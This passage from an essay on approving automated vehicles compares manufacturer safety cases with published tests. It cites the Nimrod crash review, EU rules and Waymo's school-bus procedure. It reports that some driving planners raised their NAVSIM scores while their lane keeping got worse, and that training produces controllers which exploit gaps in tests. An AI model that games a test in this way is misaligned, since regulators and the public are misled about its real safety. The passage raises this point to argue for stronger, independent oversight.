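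A military aircraft accident lends some support to this criticism. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger despite an outside check, and that the people who prepared and checked the case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

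Supporters of the argued case can reply that a published test soon becomes a training target. Several planners improved their NAVSIM scores while getting worse at keeping to their lanes, and a company could likewise train on an official course. Fixed tests are also better at catching hazards common to all designs than hazards specific to one. An auditor who read Waymo's procedure for school buses could have asked what a car would do if a remote assistant answered wrongly. A standard test with a stopped bus would probably not have covered that case.

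Some rules combine the two. The EU's existing regulation for fully automated vehicles sets performance requirements and tests, and also requires documentation from the manufacturer because the systems are so complex (EUR-Lex). China's representative told the UN working group that China's rules would add more detailed provisions to the global template. The resulting standard is mandatory for new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

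Published tests alone seem a weak basis for approving a learned controller, because training so readily produces controllers that exploit whatever a test leaves out. Authorities could require a safety case and also run their own tests, using secret scenarios that change for each application. A company couldn't train on those scenarios, and a failure would be hard to explain away in the safety case. The audit would still depend on auditors who are independent and can see the reward function, the training data and the failed test runs.
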